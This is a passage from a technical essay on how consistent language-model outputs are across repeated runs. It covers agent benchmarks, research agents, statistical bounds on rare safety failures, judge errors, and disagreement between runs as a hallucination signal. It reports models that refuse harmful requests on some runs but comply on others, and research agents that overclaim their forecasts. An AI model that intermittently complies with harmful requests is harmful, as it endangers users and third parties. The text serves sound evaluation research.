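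- *Resource consistency* measures how much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs. For each quantity, the standard deviation is divided by the mean. The score is e^(−v), where v is the average of these ratios, so it is 0.37 when the standard deviations equal the means.

Outcome consistency was low across the models. The agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Resource use also varied widely, especially on GAIA, where agents search the open web.

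The outcome score is biased upward when there are few runs. A task that succeeds half the time is as inconsistent as possible and should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly. They split three to two with probability 20/32, which scores 0.04, and four to one with probability 10/32, which scores 0.36. With probability 2/32 they all agree, which scores 1. The average is 0.2. With K runs, the expected score is

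(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

Replacing a score C with (KC − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias, so with five runs a score of 0.2 becomes 0 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues note that their formula uses the biased variance, but they don't correct for it. Because every model had five runs, the bias doesn't change the expected ranking, but it shrinks the gaps between models by a fifth and means the scores can't be compared with those from a study that used more runs.

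The score's dependence on accuracy is a bigger problem. After the correction, the score equals twice the percent agreement minus 1, so an agent that fails every task on every run scores a perfect 1. An agent with an average accuracy of 95% or 5% can't have a true score below 0.81, while one with an average accuracy of 50% can have any true score from 0 to 1. This contradicts Rabanser and colleagues' description of their metrics as independent of raw accuracy.

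This complicates Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may instead be consistent because they fail more tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues themselves use consistent failure to explain why some models' consistency rose on GAIA's harder levels. pass^k avoids this ambiguity because consistent failure does not raise the score.

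Their main result is that 24 months of model releases brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The overall reliability score covers agreement between runs, but also tolerance of rewording and technical faults, and how well agents predict their own success. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the score.

They do report that consistency improved little, but the comparison puts newer models at a disadvantage. The older chat models ran at temperature zero, while the reasoning models, most of them newer, sampled at their default settings. The extra sampling noise may therefore have hidden some of the expected improvement. The results still describe what users of those models would get.

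### Simple questions and their variants

Models are also inconsistent on short questions that people find easy, where they have fewer chances to go wrong than agents do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

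The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try. Their average fell to 85.8% on *family pass^4*, which requires consistent success across repeated runs and variants. Individual scores on this measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish pass^4, which covers repeats of a single prompt, from family pass^4, which covers variants of a question. Only pass^4 concerns run-to-run inconsistency. The drop from one-try accuracy to pass^4 measures variation under an identical input. Any further drop to family pass^4 occurs because a model handles some variants better than others.

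The family score can fall well below one-try accuracy even if a model never changes an answer. Suppose a model always answers 528 of the 544 prompts correctly and always fails the other 16, for an accuracy of 97%. If those 16 prompts belong to 16 different families, it passes only 120 of the 136 families, or 88%. This model would still match the top models' 100% on family pass@4, the at-least-once version, if one success anywhere in a family is enough.

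Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes the pass requirement as solving all four variants across repeated attempts. If that means four attempts at each variant, passing a family of four variants requires 16 correct answers. A model that was right on 97% of runs for every prompt would pass only 61% of families. The top models did much better than that, which would mean their errors are concentrated on particular prompts. The types of error also suggest this, since 73% of wrong answers across the models came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects.

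Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore oversamples questions that are hard for models or that they answer inconsistently, so its scores don't show how often models fail everyday questions in general.

Rojas also warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks as its errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing 23 steps without an error is just under half, assuming errors at different steps are independent. Pan and colleagues caution against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, and point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Testing the whole workflow repeatedly avoids the need to assume independence between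 steps.

### Research agents given identical data

Inconsistency is harder to notice when the user doesn't know the answer, as in research. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents simulated financial data whose true structure was known. Each dataset contained 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors. Each agent could write code, try different models and then decide whether its forecast would beat the historical average.

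Liu ran 40 of the datasets three times with each agent. Half contained a weak but real predictor and half contained none.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three runs agree, no predictor | 80% | 85% | 70% | 45% |
| All three runs agree, weak predictor | 85% | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| Two runs disagree, all datasets | 12% | 15% | 20% | 47% |

The 47% for Qwen3-32B follows from the two rows above it, because whenever three yes/no conclusions are not unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs differ. This model's three conclusions agreed on 30% of datasets, compared with 25% expected from three coin tosses. The commercial agents were much more consistent, but each percentage in the first two rows is based on only 20 datasets. At that sample size, an agreement rate of 80% has a 95% interval from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to rank those three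 agents.

Unanimous conclusions could also be wrong. In a larger set of 110 datasets without a predictor, the four agents claimed their forecasts would win in 16% to 44% of cases, while a conventional statistical test found a predictor in 8%.

Because runs disagree, researchers can easily mislead themselves by running an agent three times and reporting a discovery if any run finds one. When the runs disagree on a dataset without a predictor, one or two of the three report a false positive. A single run would then have a one-third or two-thirds chance of being wrong, but this rule always gives a false positive. Opus's runs disagreed on 20% of such datasets, so the rule would raise its overall false-positive rate by 7 to 13 percentage points. Terra's would rise by 10 to 20 points.

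Liu proposes that the agent submit a forecast and that the researcher apply a test, chosen in advance, to data the agent has not seen. The agent then no longer decides how much evidence is enough. It may still submit a different forecast on each run, so the researcher should also decide in advance how many runs to make and how to combine the forecasts.

### Whether greater capability makes consistency redundant

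An agent that succeeds on every run of every task is perfectly consistent, so these measures might stop adding information as models improve. Humanity's First Exam gives this some support. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 was 80.1 points for one of the 18 models tested but only 7.6 for the best model, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can behave as differently as A and B, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

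The possible size of such differences depends on the number of repeats. For an average accuracy p̄, pass^k lies between p̄^k and p̄. At 99% accuracy, pass^8 is between 92% and 99%, so the average already gives users most of the information they need. But if a service must handle the same request correctly 1,000 times in a row, pass^1000 could be anywhere from 37% to 99.9%, even at 99.9% accuracy.

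Greater capability can also increase inconsistency at first, because a model that always failed a task usually starts solving it on some runs before it solves it on every run. GPT-5, for example, solved some of GAIA's Level 3 questions on only some runs. Consistency measures are therefore likely to remain useful for the hardest tasks models can do, even if they become redundant on older tests.

### When variation is useful

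The other objection is that people sometimes want different answers. Someone who asks for ideas twice would be disappointed to get the same list. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that evaluators drop or reweight measures that don't suit the application. They add that an agent with several ways of working may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and that training too heavily for consistency could discourage the exploration that leads to new strategies.

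This is a good reason not to demand identical text or actions, but it is a weaker objection to pass^k. A brainstorming tool can produce different ideas on every run and still succeed every time, if success means a useful list. Users usually want acceptable results every time. In customer service, requiring only an acceptable result may be too loose, because two customers with the same claim should get the same refund.

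Variation in success can be an advantage when something can check the results. If a test suite reliably identifies working code, Agent B will solve 99.8% of tasks within four attempts, while Agent A will still solve only 80%. Without a check, users see B fail on one run in five, and the failures can occur on any task. A is then easier to manage, if someone has identified the 20 tasks it always fails.

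## Repeated runs in safety evaluations

A safety evaluation often sends a model a set of harmful prompts, collects one response to each and counts the refusals. A single refusal is weak evidence that the model reliably refuses that prompt, because a model that complied on 40% of runs would still refuse on 60%. A safety claim about a prompt depends on how likely the model is to comply with it. For most harmful prompts that probability is close to zero, and a few runs give very little information about a probability that small.

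### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model refuses a prompt on all n runs. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 95% | 45% | 14% | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.03% |

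Twenty refusals in a row are therefore compatible with a model that complies on one run in seven.

The approximation 3/n is known in medicine as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. Drug companies use it for side effects that no trial participant had, and regulators require them to, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

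The bound is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the data, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Multiplying 14% by 100,000 future uses would forecast 14,000 failures of a kind nobody has observed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that bounds chosen out of caution can distort later calculations like this one, and recommends a Bayesian estimate that draws on what is already known. The choice of starting assumption matters when no failures have been observed. After 20 clean runs, two standard "uninformative" assumptions give average failure rates of 4.5% and 2.4%. Results from similar prompts are a better starting point than either.

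The bound also depends on what the claim covers. Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts on all 20 runs each.

| Claim about | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The worst of these 100 prompts | 14% |
| The average over these 100 prompts | 3/2,000, or 0.15% |
| The average over new prompts of the same kind | 3/100, or 3% |

The last bound depends only on the number of prompts. If the model always failed on 3% of all such prompts, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, and rerunning those 100 prompts any number of times would not reveal the problem.

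### The same failure rate, spread differently

Suppose Model C always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while Model D fails 1% of the time on every prompt. With one run per prompt, both have an expected failure rate of 1%. With more runs per prompt, Model C still fails on only 1% of prompts, but the share of prompts on which Model D fails at least once is expected to grow.

| Tries per prompt | C: prompts with at least one failure | D: prompts with at least one failure |
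|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% |

Someone who sends Model D any given harmful request 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one harmful answer. With Model C, 99% of harmful requests get only safe answers, however often people repeat them.

The expected number of failures is the same for both models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) calculates it as the number of requests multiplied by the mean failure rate. This formula holds without the paper's assumption of independent runs, as long as the mean rate is right for the actual traffic. A rate measured on harmful prompts would greatly overstate failures in ordinary use. Independence does affect the chance of at least one failure. For example, a service with a million requests a day and a failure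 rate of one in a million can expect one failure a day, and if runs are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

Real models fall between C and D. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran two small models on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and policies. They ran each prompt five times and then, in a separate test, 150 times.

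| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failed runs, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The mean hardly changed, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Nearly all 5,694 prompts would have produced a failure within 150 runs if Qwen had failed at the same rate on each, compared with only about 430 if it had always failed on some prompts and never on the rest. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen passed five times, 16% produced at least one failure in the longer test.

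Extra runs make a mean more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it, so if they seem to shift the mean in a study, the shift needs another explanation. In Broadwater's study of 90 AIR-Bench prompts, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 with three runs per prompt at temperature zero, yet 19.5% of its answers failed with 100 runs at the same temperature. Under the study's scoring rules, the labels from the 100 runs correspond to a score of about 0.88. The gap between the two scores is much too large to be chance variation in 270 answers, so something else, perhaps the judging, probably differed between the two tests.

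The study shows how much a failure rate depends on the definition of failure. Gemma's rate was 4.2 times that of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B when only harmful answers counted. Adding answers that did not clearly refuse raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish, which only GPT-OSS produced, lowered it to 2.5.

### Refusals that change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt in 20 configurations, one for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels in different configurations.

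This range includes the effect of changing the temperature. Comparing the five seeds at a single temperature gives the run-to-run inconsistency.

| Prompts with more than one label | All 20 runs | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
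| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

The first column is higher partly because 20 runs have more chances to differ than five.

Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen merged those two categories, the average share of prompts with a change dropped from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability also varied by topic. The most common label applied to fewer than 16 of the 20 runs for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but for only 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall figure doesn't separate these topics, even though inconsistency on song lyrics is much less dangerous than inconsistency on weapons.

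Even so, running each prompt only once would miss many cases of full compliance. A model complied fully at least once on 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs. The 11.4% figure implies that on about 400 of these, the same model did not fully comply on at least one other run.

The judge contributed some of the variation. With Llama 3.1 70B as a second judge, 32% of Llama 3.1 8B's prompts showed a change, compared with 27.3% when Claude was the judge. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labelled. Keeping only the answers they agreed on lowered the share of prompts with a change from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen rightly warns against treating this drop as judge noise, since answers that judges disagree on are often borderline, and an inconsistent model produces more of them.

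At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text on all five runs for 154 prompts, but the Claude judge gave mixed labels on nine of them (5.8%). Llama gave identical answers for 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on one. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 50 of the 81.

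Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because the majority label of three runs matched that of all 20 on 95% of prompts. This standard is reasonable for predicting a model's usual response but wrong for a safety claim. If a model complies with a dangerous request on 3 of 20 runs, its majority label is "refuse", and reproducing that label does not reveal that the model sometimes complies.

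### Ten thousand answers per query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took the 313 harmful queries of the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adversarial rewording, and collected 10,000 answers to each from five small open-weight models at temperature 1. They compared these with a single greedy answer.

| Queries with at least one harmful answer | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
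|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking of models can change with the number of samples per query. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With few samples per query, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen, but by 1,000 samples per query, it gave harmful answers to more queries than Qwen.

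The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so a single answer sampled at temperature 1 would have been a better baseline. The 74.0% is the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. It doesn't measure how often they did so, because a query with one harmful answer counts the same as a query with 5,000.

### How rare judge errors add up

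A measure that counts a prompt as a failure if any of its runs fails also counts false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of safe answers at random, then among prompts that always get safe answers, the share with at least one false alarm after N runs is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

Medical screening has the same difficulty with rare conditions. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Every positive result is correct if the test never gives a false alarm, but only 4.9% are correct if it gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people.

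Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the judging method can change the measured failure rate. They sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to the old Llama 2 7B model and judged the answers in two ways. The first method counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. The second, stricter method used a language model to assess whether the answer was specific and convincing. With one answer per request, neither method found a failure. With 100 answers per request, the first found at least one failure on every request and the second on half of them. Some of the answers counted by the first method were incoherent or off the subject. The second method's 50% is more credible, but a judge that wrongly flagged just 0.7% of answers at random would also produce about 50% from a model that never failed.

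With 10,000 samples, a judge that wrongly flagged just one in 7,400 safe answers would produce the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, even if every answer were safe. They acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but don't estimate how many queries were flagged only because of such mistakes.

Their other results provide a partial check. The same judge scored all five models, and an error rate above about one in 51,000 would have produced more flagged queries for Olmo than the 17.9% they found. If the judge was equally accurate on every model, false alarms could therefore have affected at most 18% of Llama's queries, and at least 68% must have had a truly harmful answer. However, a judge can be much less reliable on one model's answers than on another's. In Larsen's data, the Claude judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers but to 3.61% of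 such pairs from Qwen 2.5.

False alarms raise the share of prompts with any flagged answer less when they fall on the same few prompts. In the AIR-Bench study, one author checked 200 answers by hand and agreed with 81% of the judge's failure labels. If a fifth of Gemma's flagged answers were false alarms spread evenly over the prompts, about 16% of prompts would have had at least one within 150 runs. Only 5% had any flagged answer, so the false alarms must have been either concentrated on a few prompts or rarer than in the hand-checked sample.

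A person can confirm that a query can produce a harmful answer by reading its flagged answers. One harmful answer per query is enough, so for Llama-3.1-8B this could take as few as 232 readings out of more than three million answers. Having the judge score the flagged answers again would remove random errors but not consistent ones. Neither check finds failures that the judge missed, and in the AIR-Bench check the judge caught only 76% of the failures the human reader found.

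### Estimating rare failures by reweighting

The relative precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures observed. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimating a rate of one in a million with the same relative precision would take about ten million runs on a single prompt.

*Importance sampling* reduces this cost. Instead of sampling from the model's own distribution, the evaluator samples from a second distribution in which the rare event is more common, and then corrects for the substitution. Let p(x) be the probability of answer x under the model, q(x) its probability under the second distribution, and h(x) equal 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if not. With k samples drawn from q, the estimate of the model's failure rate is

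(1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

An evaluation can sample from a second distribution that produces failures more often, then weight each failure by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the second distribution. Suppose failures have a total probability of 0.1% under the model and 50% under the second distribution, and every failure has the same weight, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 250 of 500 samples from the second distribution will be failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 250 × 0.002/500 = 0.1%. With 500 samples from the model itself, there is a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

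Angell and colleagues found that this method matched their 10,000-sample estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Around 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

The method requires the exact probability of each answer under the model and, in its published form, the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't apply it to most commercial models. If the second distribution rarely produces some type of failure that the model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no direct test could check. An estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the query, and harmless paraphrases often changed it by several orders of magnitude.

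### From a small test to deployment volume

A test with a thousand queries can't include the one-in-a-million query that a popular service will eventually receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the failure rates of such queries from the highest rates seen in a small test. They forecast three quantities for n future queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest per-item failure probability among the n queries.
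- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

Aggregate risk can be high even if every p_i is low, as with Model D.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. In many distributions, the largest values follow a regular pattern as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln p is a power law in n, where p is the highest failure probability expected among n queries. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by the same factor. They fit this power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

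Suppose the highest failure probability, p, is typically 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Extending this pattern gives the following forecast.

| Queries | −ln p | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.0% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using older versions of Claude. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The forecasts are accurate enough to tell a negligible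 risk from a serious one, but not to choose between two models with similar risks.

The forecasts assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. Attackers adapt to what works and ordinary users find new uses, so this is the assumption most likely to fail. A forecast based on ten values is also sensitive to which queries were in the test. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues could check was a factor of about a thousand, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

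Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their reweighted estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries to predict the highest failure probabilities among the rest, and the predictions were close. They split a single pool at random, so the test automatically met the same-distribution assumption.

### Choosing a measure and a number of runs

| Safety question | What to report | Runs needed |
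|---|---|---|
| How many failures will a given volume of requests produce? | Mean failure rate | One per prompt, on as many prompts as possible |
| How many prompts can fail if someone asks k times? | Distribution of failure rates across prompts | At least k per prompt |
| Is the failure rate on a prompt below p_max? | Upper bound | About 3/p_max, all without a failure |

A mean is enough when harms simply add up, as with rude or unhelpful answers. Repeated runs add little to the mean, as the AIR-Bench results show.

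The distribution of answers across runs matters when a person can retry a prompt, or when a single harmful answer is enough to cause harm. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, but those estimates were averages over many prompts, with failure rates of around 5 to 8%. For a single prompt with a 1% failure rate, 50 runs will include no failures 61% of the time.

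An evaluator who can't run every prompt hundreds of times can run each one a few times and then rerun those that seem most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of five runs to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked highest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Rerunning those prompts finds failures faster than rerunning prompts chosen at random, but most of the hidden failures were in the other 90%. The evaluator also can't simply average the extra runs with the rest, because they come from prompts chosen for being risky.

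To support a claim that a particular failure is very rare, an evaluator should report an upper bound on its rate. Showing that a prompt's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one of n runs fails, the bound rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n. The evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance and report every attempt. A model with a 14% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, so someone who restarts the count after each failure has about an even chance of getting 20 passes in a row within 14 attempts.

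The number of runs needed grows quickly when the claim concerns repeated use. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that k future uses of a prompt have at most a 5% chance of producing any failure. This takes about 58 failure-free runs for every future use, or 58,000 runs for a prompt that people will send 1,000 times. Direct testing can't show that a failure will almost never happen across millions of uses, so that claim has to rest on reweighted estimates or forecasts, which require additional assumptions.

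## When disagreement between runs signals uncertainty

Someone who asks a deployed model a question usually has no answer key. Repeated runs can partly make up for this, because a model that doesn't know the answer often gives a different one each time. The inference has four steps:

1. The model lacks the knowledge that the question requires.
2. It therefore spreads its probability over several answers.
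3. Runs drawn from that spread disagree.
4. Disagreement between runs therefore predicts that an answer is wrong.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because Messi appears often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, but the model still samples one, which will probably be false. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this guessing to training that rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance.

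Disagreement between runs is an imperfect sign of uncertainty. Runs can agree on a wrong answer if a misconception that is common in the training text concentrates the probability on it. They can also disagree for reasons other than ignorance, for example because the question has several good answers.

### From majority voting to semantic entropy

Researchers first used repeated runs to improve answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason through each problem 40 times and took the most common final answer. This method, *self-consistency*, assumes that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while incorrect ones reach various answers. One problem asks how far Henry cycled between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's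 PaLM-540B answered 40 with greedy decoding, but two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations.

Wang and colleagues raised PaLM's accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4% by taking the most common answer across runs. They also noticed that accuracy was higher on problems where more runs agreed, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

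SelfCheckGPT used disagreement between runs to find false sentences in prose. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style passages, then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. A second model checked every sentence of the original against each of the 20 versions, and the sentence's score was the share of versions that did not support it. Human annotators had found errors in 73% of the sentences, so a random order would give an average precision of 73% for finding the false ones. Ranking sentences by score gave 93%. For finding the accurate sentences, average precision was 67%, compared with 27% for a random order.

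*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by mutual entailment and calculate

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose ten runs answer the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets.

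| Answer | Runs | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (correct) | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.80 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. It depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it would still be 0.80 if seven runs had given the wrong answer G12D and two the correct one.

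Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% when they calculated entropy from the exact wording. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old, so these results show that the signal exists but not how strong it is in current models. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily between runs. Their method is not designed to catch errors that a model repeats in every run.

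### How well agreement predicts a correct answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. Each participant asked every assigned question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

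Ding measured agreement as the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and correlated it with whether that answer was right. The last two columns below are for GPQA. The last column is calculated from Ding's overall error rates and the share of questions with at least 80% agreement.

| Model | Mean agreement, GPQA | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME | Wrong, at least 80% agreement | Wrong, less agreement |
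|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 0.21 | 0.47 | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 48% | 65% |

Agreement between runs correlated with correctness in every case, but only weakly on GPQA. Low agreement was a similarly strong sign of error for all the models, with 62% to 70% of low-agreement answers wrong. High agreement was a much less dependable sign of correctness. GPT-4.1's error rate was 52% overall and 48% when at least 80% of runs agreed. The difference was small partly because 77% of its answers reached that level of agreement.

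On GPQA, the model with the highest agreement had the weakest correlation. High agreement can't be the whole explanation, because nano had the lowest agreement and almost as weak a correlation. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini is firmer because the same participants ran both on the same questions. GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.18 lower (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31), although Ding chose this comparison after earlier analyses of the data. In a rerun on 48 questions with recorded model versions, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement at equal accuracy, but the rerun was too small to confirm the difference in correlation.

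In a check of three Claude models, with ten runs on each of 48 GPQA questions, Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, at 94%, but Sonnet 4.6 was right slightly more often and had a higher correlation (0.74 compared with 0.44). Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, at 0.29. These results suggest that the strength of the signal varies between models and doesn't reliably improve with capability. The main study left out reasoning models, so its error rates may not apply to them.

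### Errors that every run repeats

On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. Ding defines "confidently wrong" as at least 80% of runs agreeing and no more than 30% being right. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors also persisted across different wordings. In the medical exam data of Niu and colleagues, the model also repeated most of its wrong answers on every run.

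Some unanimous answers depend on where an option appears in the list. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and checked whether each model still chose the same content. The majority answer stayed the same in every order on 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for mini. Repeating an identical prompt can't reveal this preference, because the order of the options never changes.

Asking another company's model is only a partial remedy. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), while Ding expected 38% by chance. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which was not significantly above chance. The models may share misconceptions from similar training data, but Ding also suspects that a few of the official answers are wrong. On one question, all four models answered D when the official answer was B.

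Disagreement between runs can also miss unsupported claims in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested four small Qwen3 models on detailed factual answers, using a web search to identify unsupported claims. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that immediately followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series, even though the later claims were nearly four times as common.

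Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model builds on whatever it has already written. For example, once a model has named the wrong university in a biography, it can add a matching degree and professor with little uncertainty. A fresh run does not start from that mistake, so comparing whole runs may catch errors that an evaluator would miss by regenerating only the later sentences.

### Less variation without more knowledge

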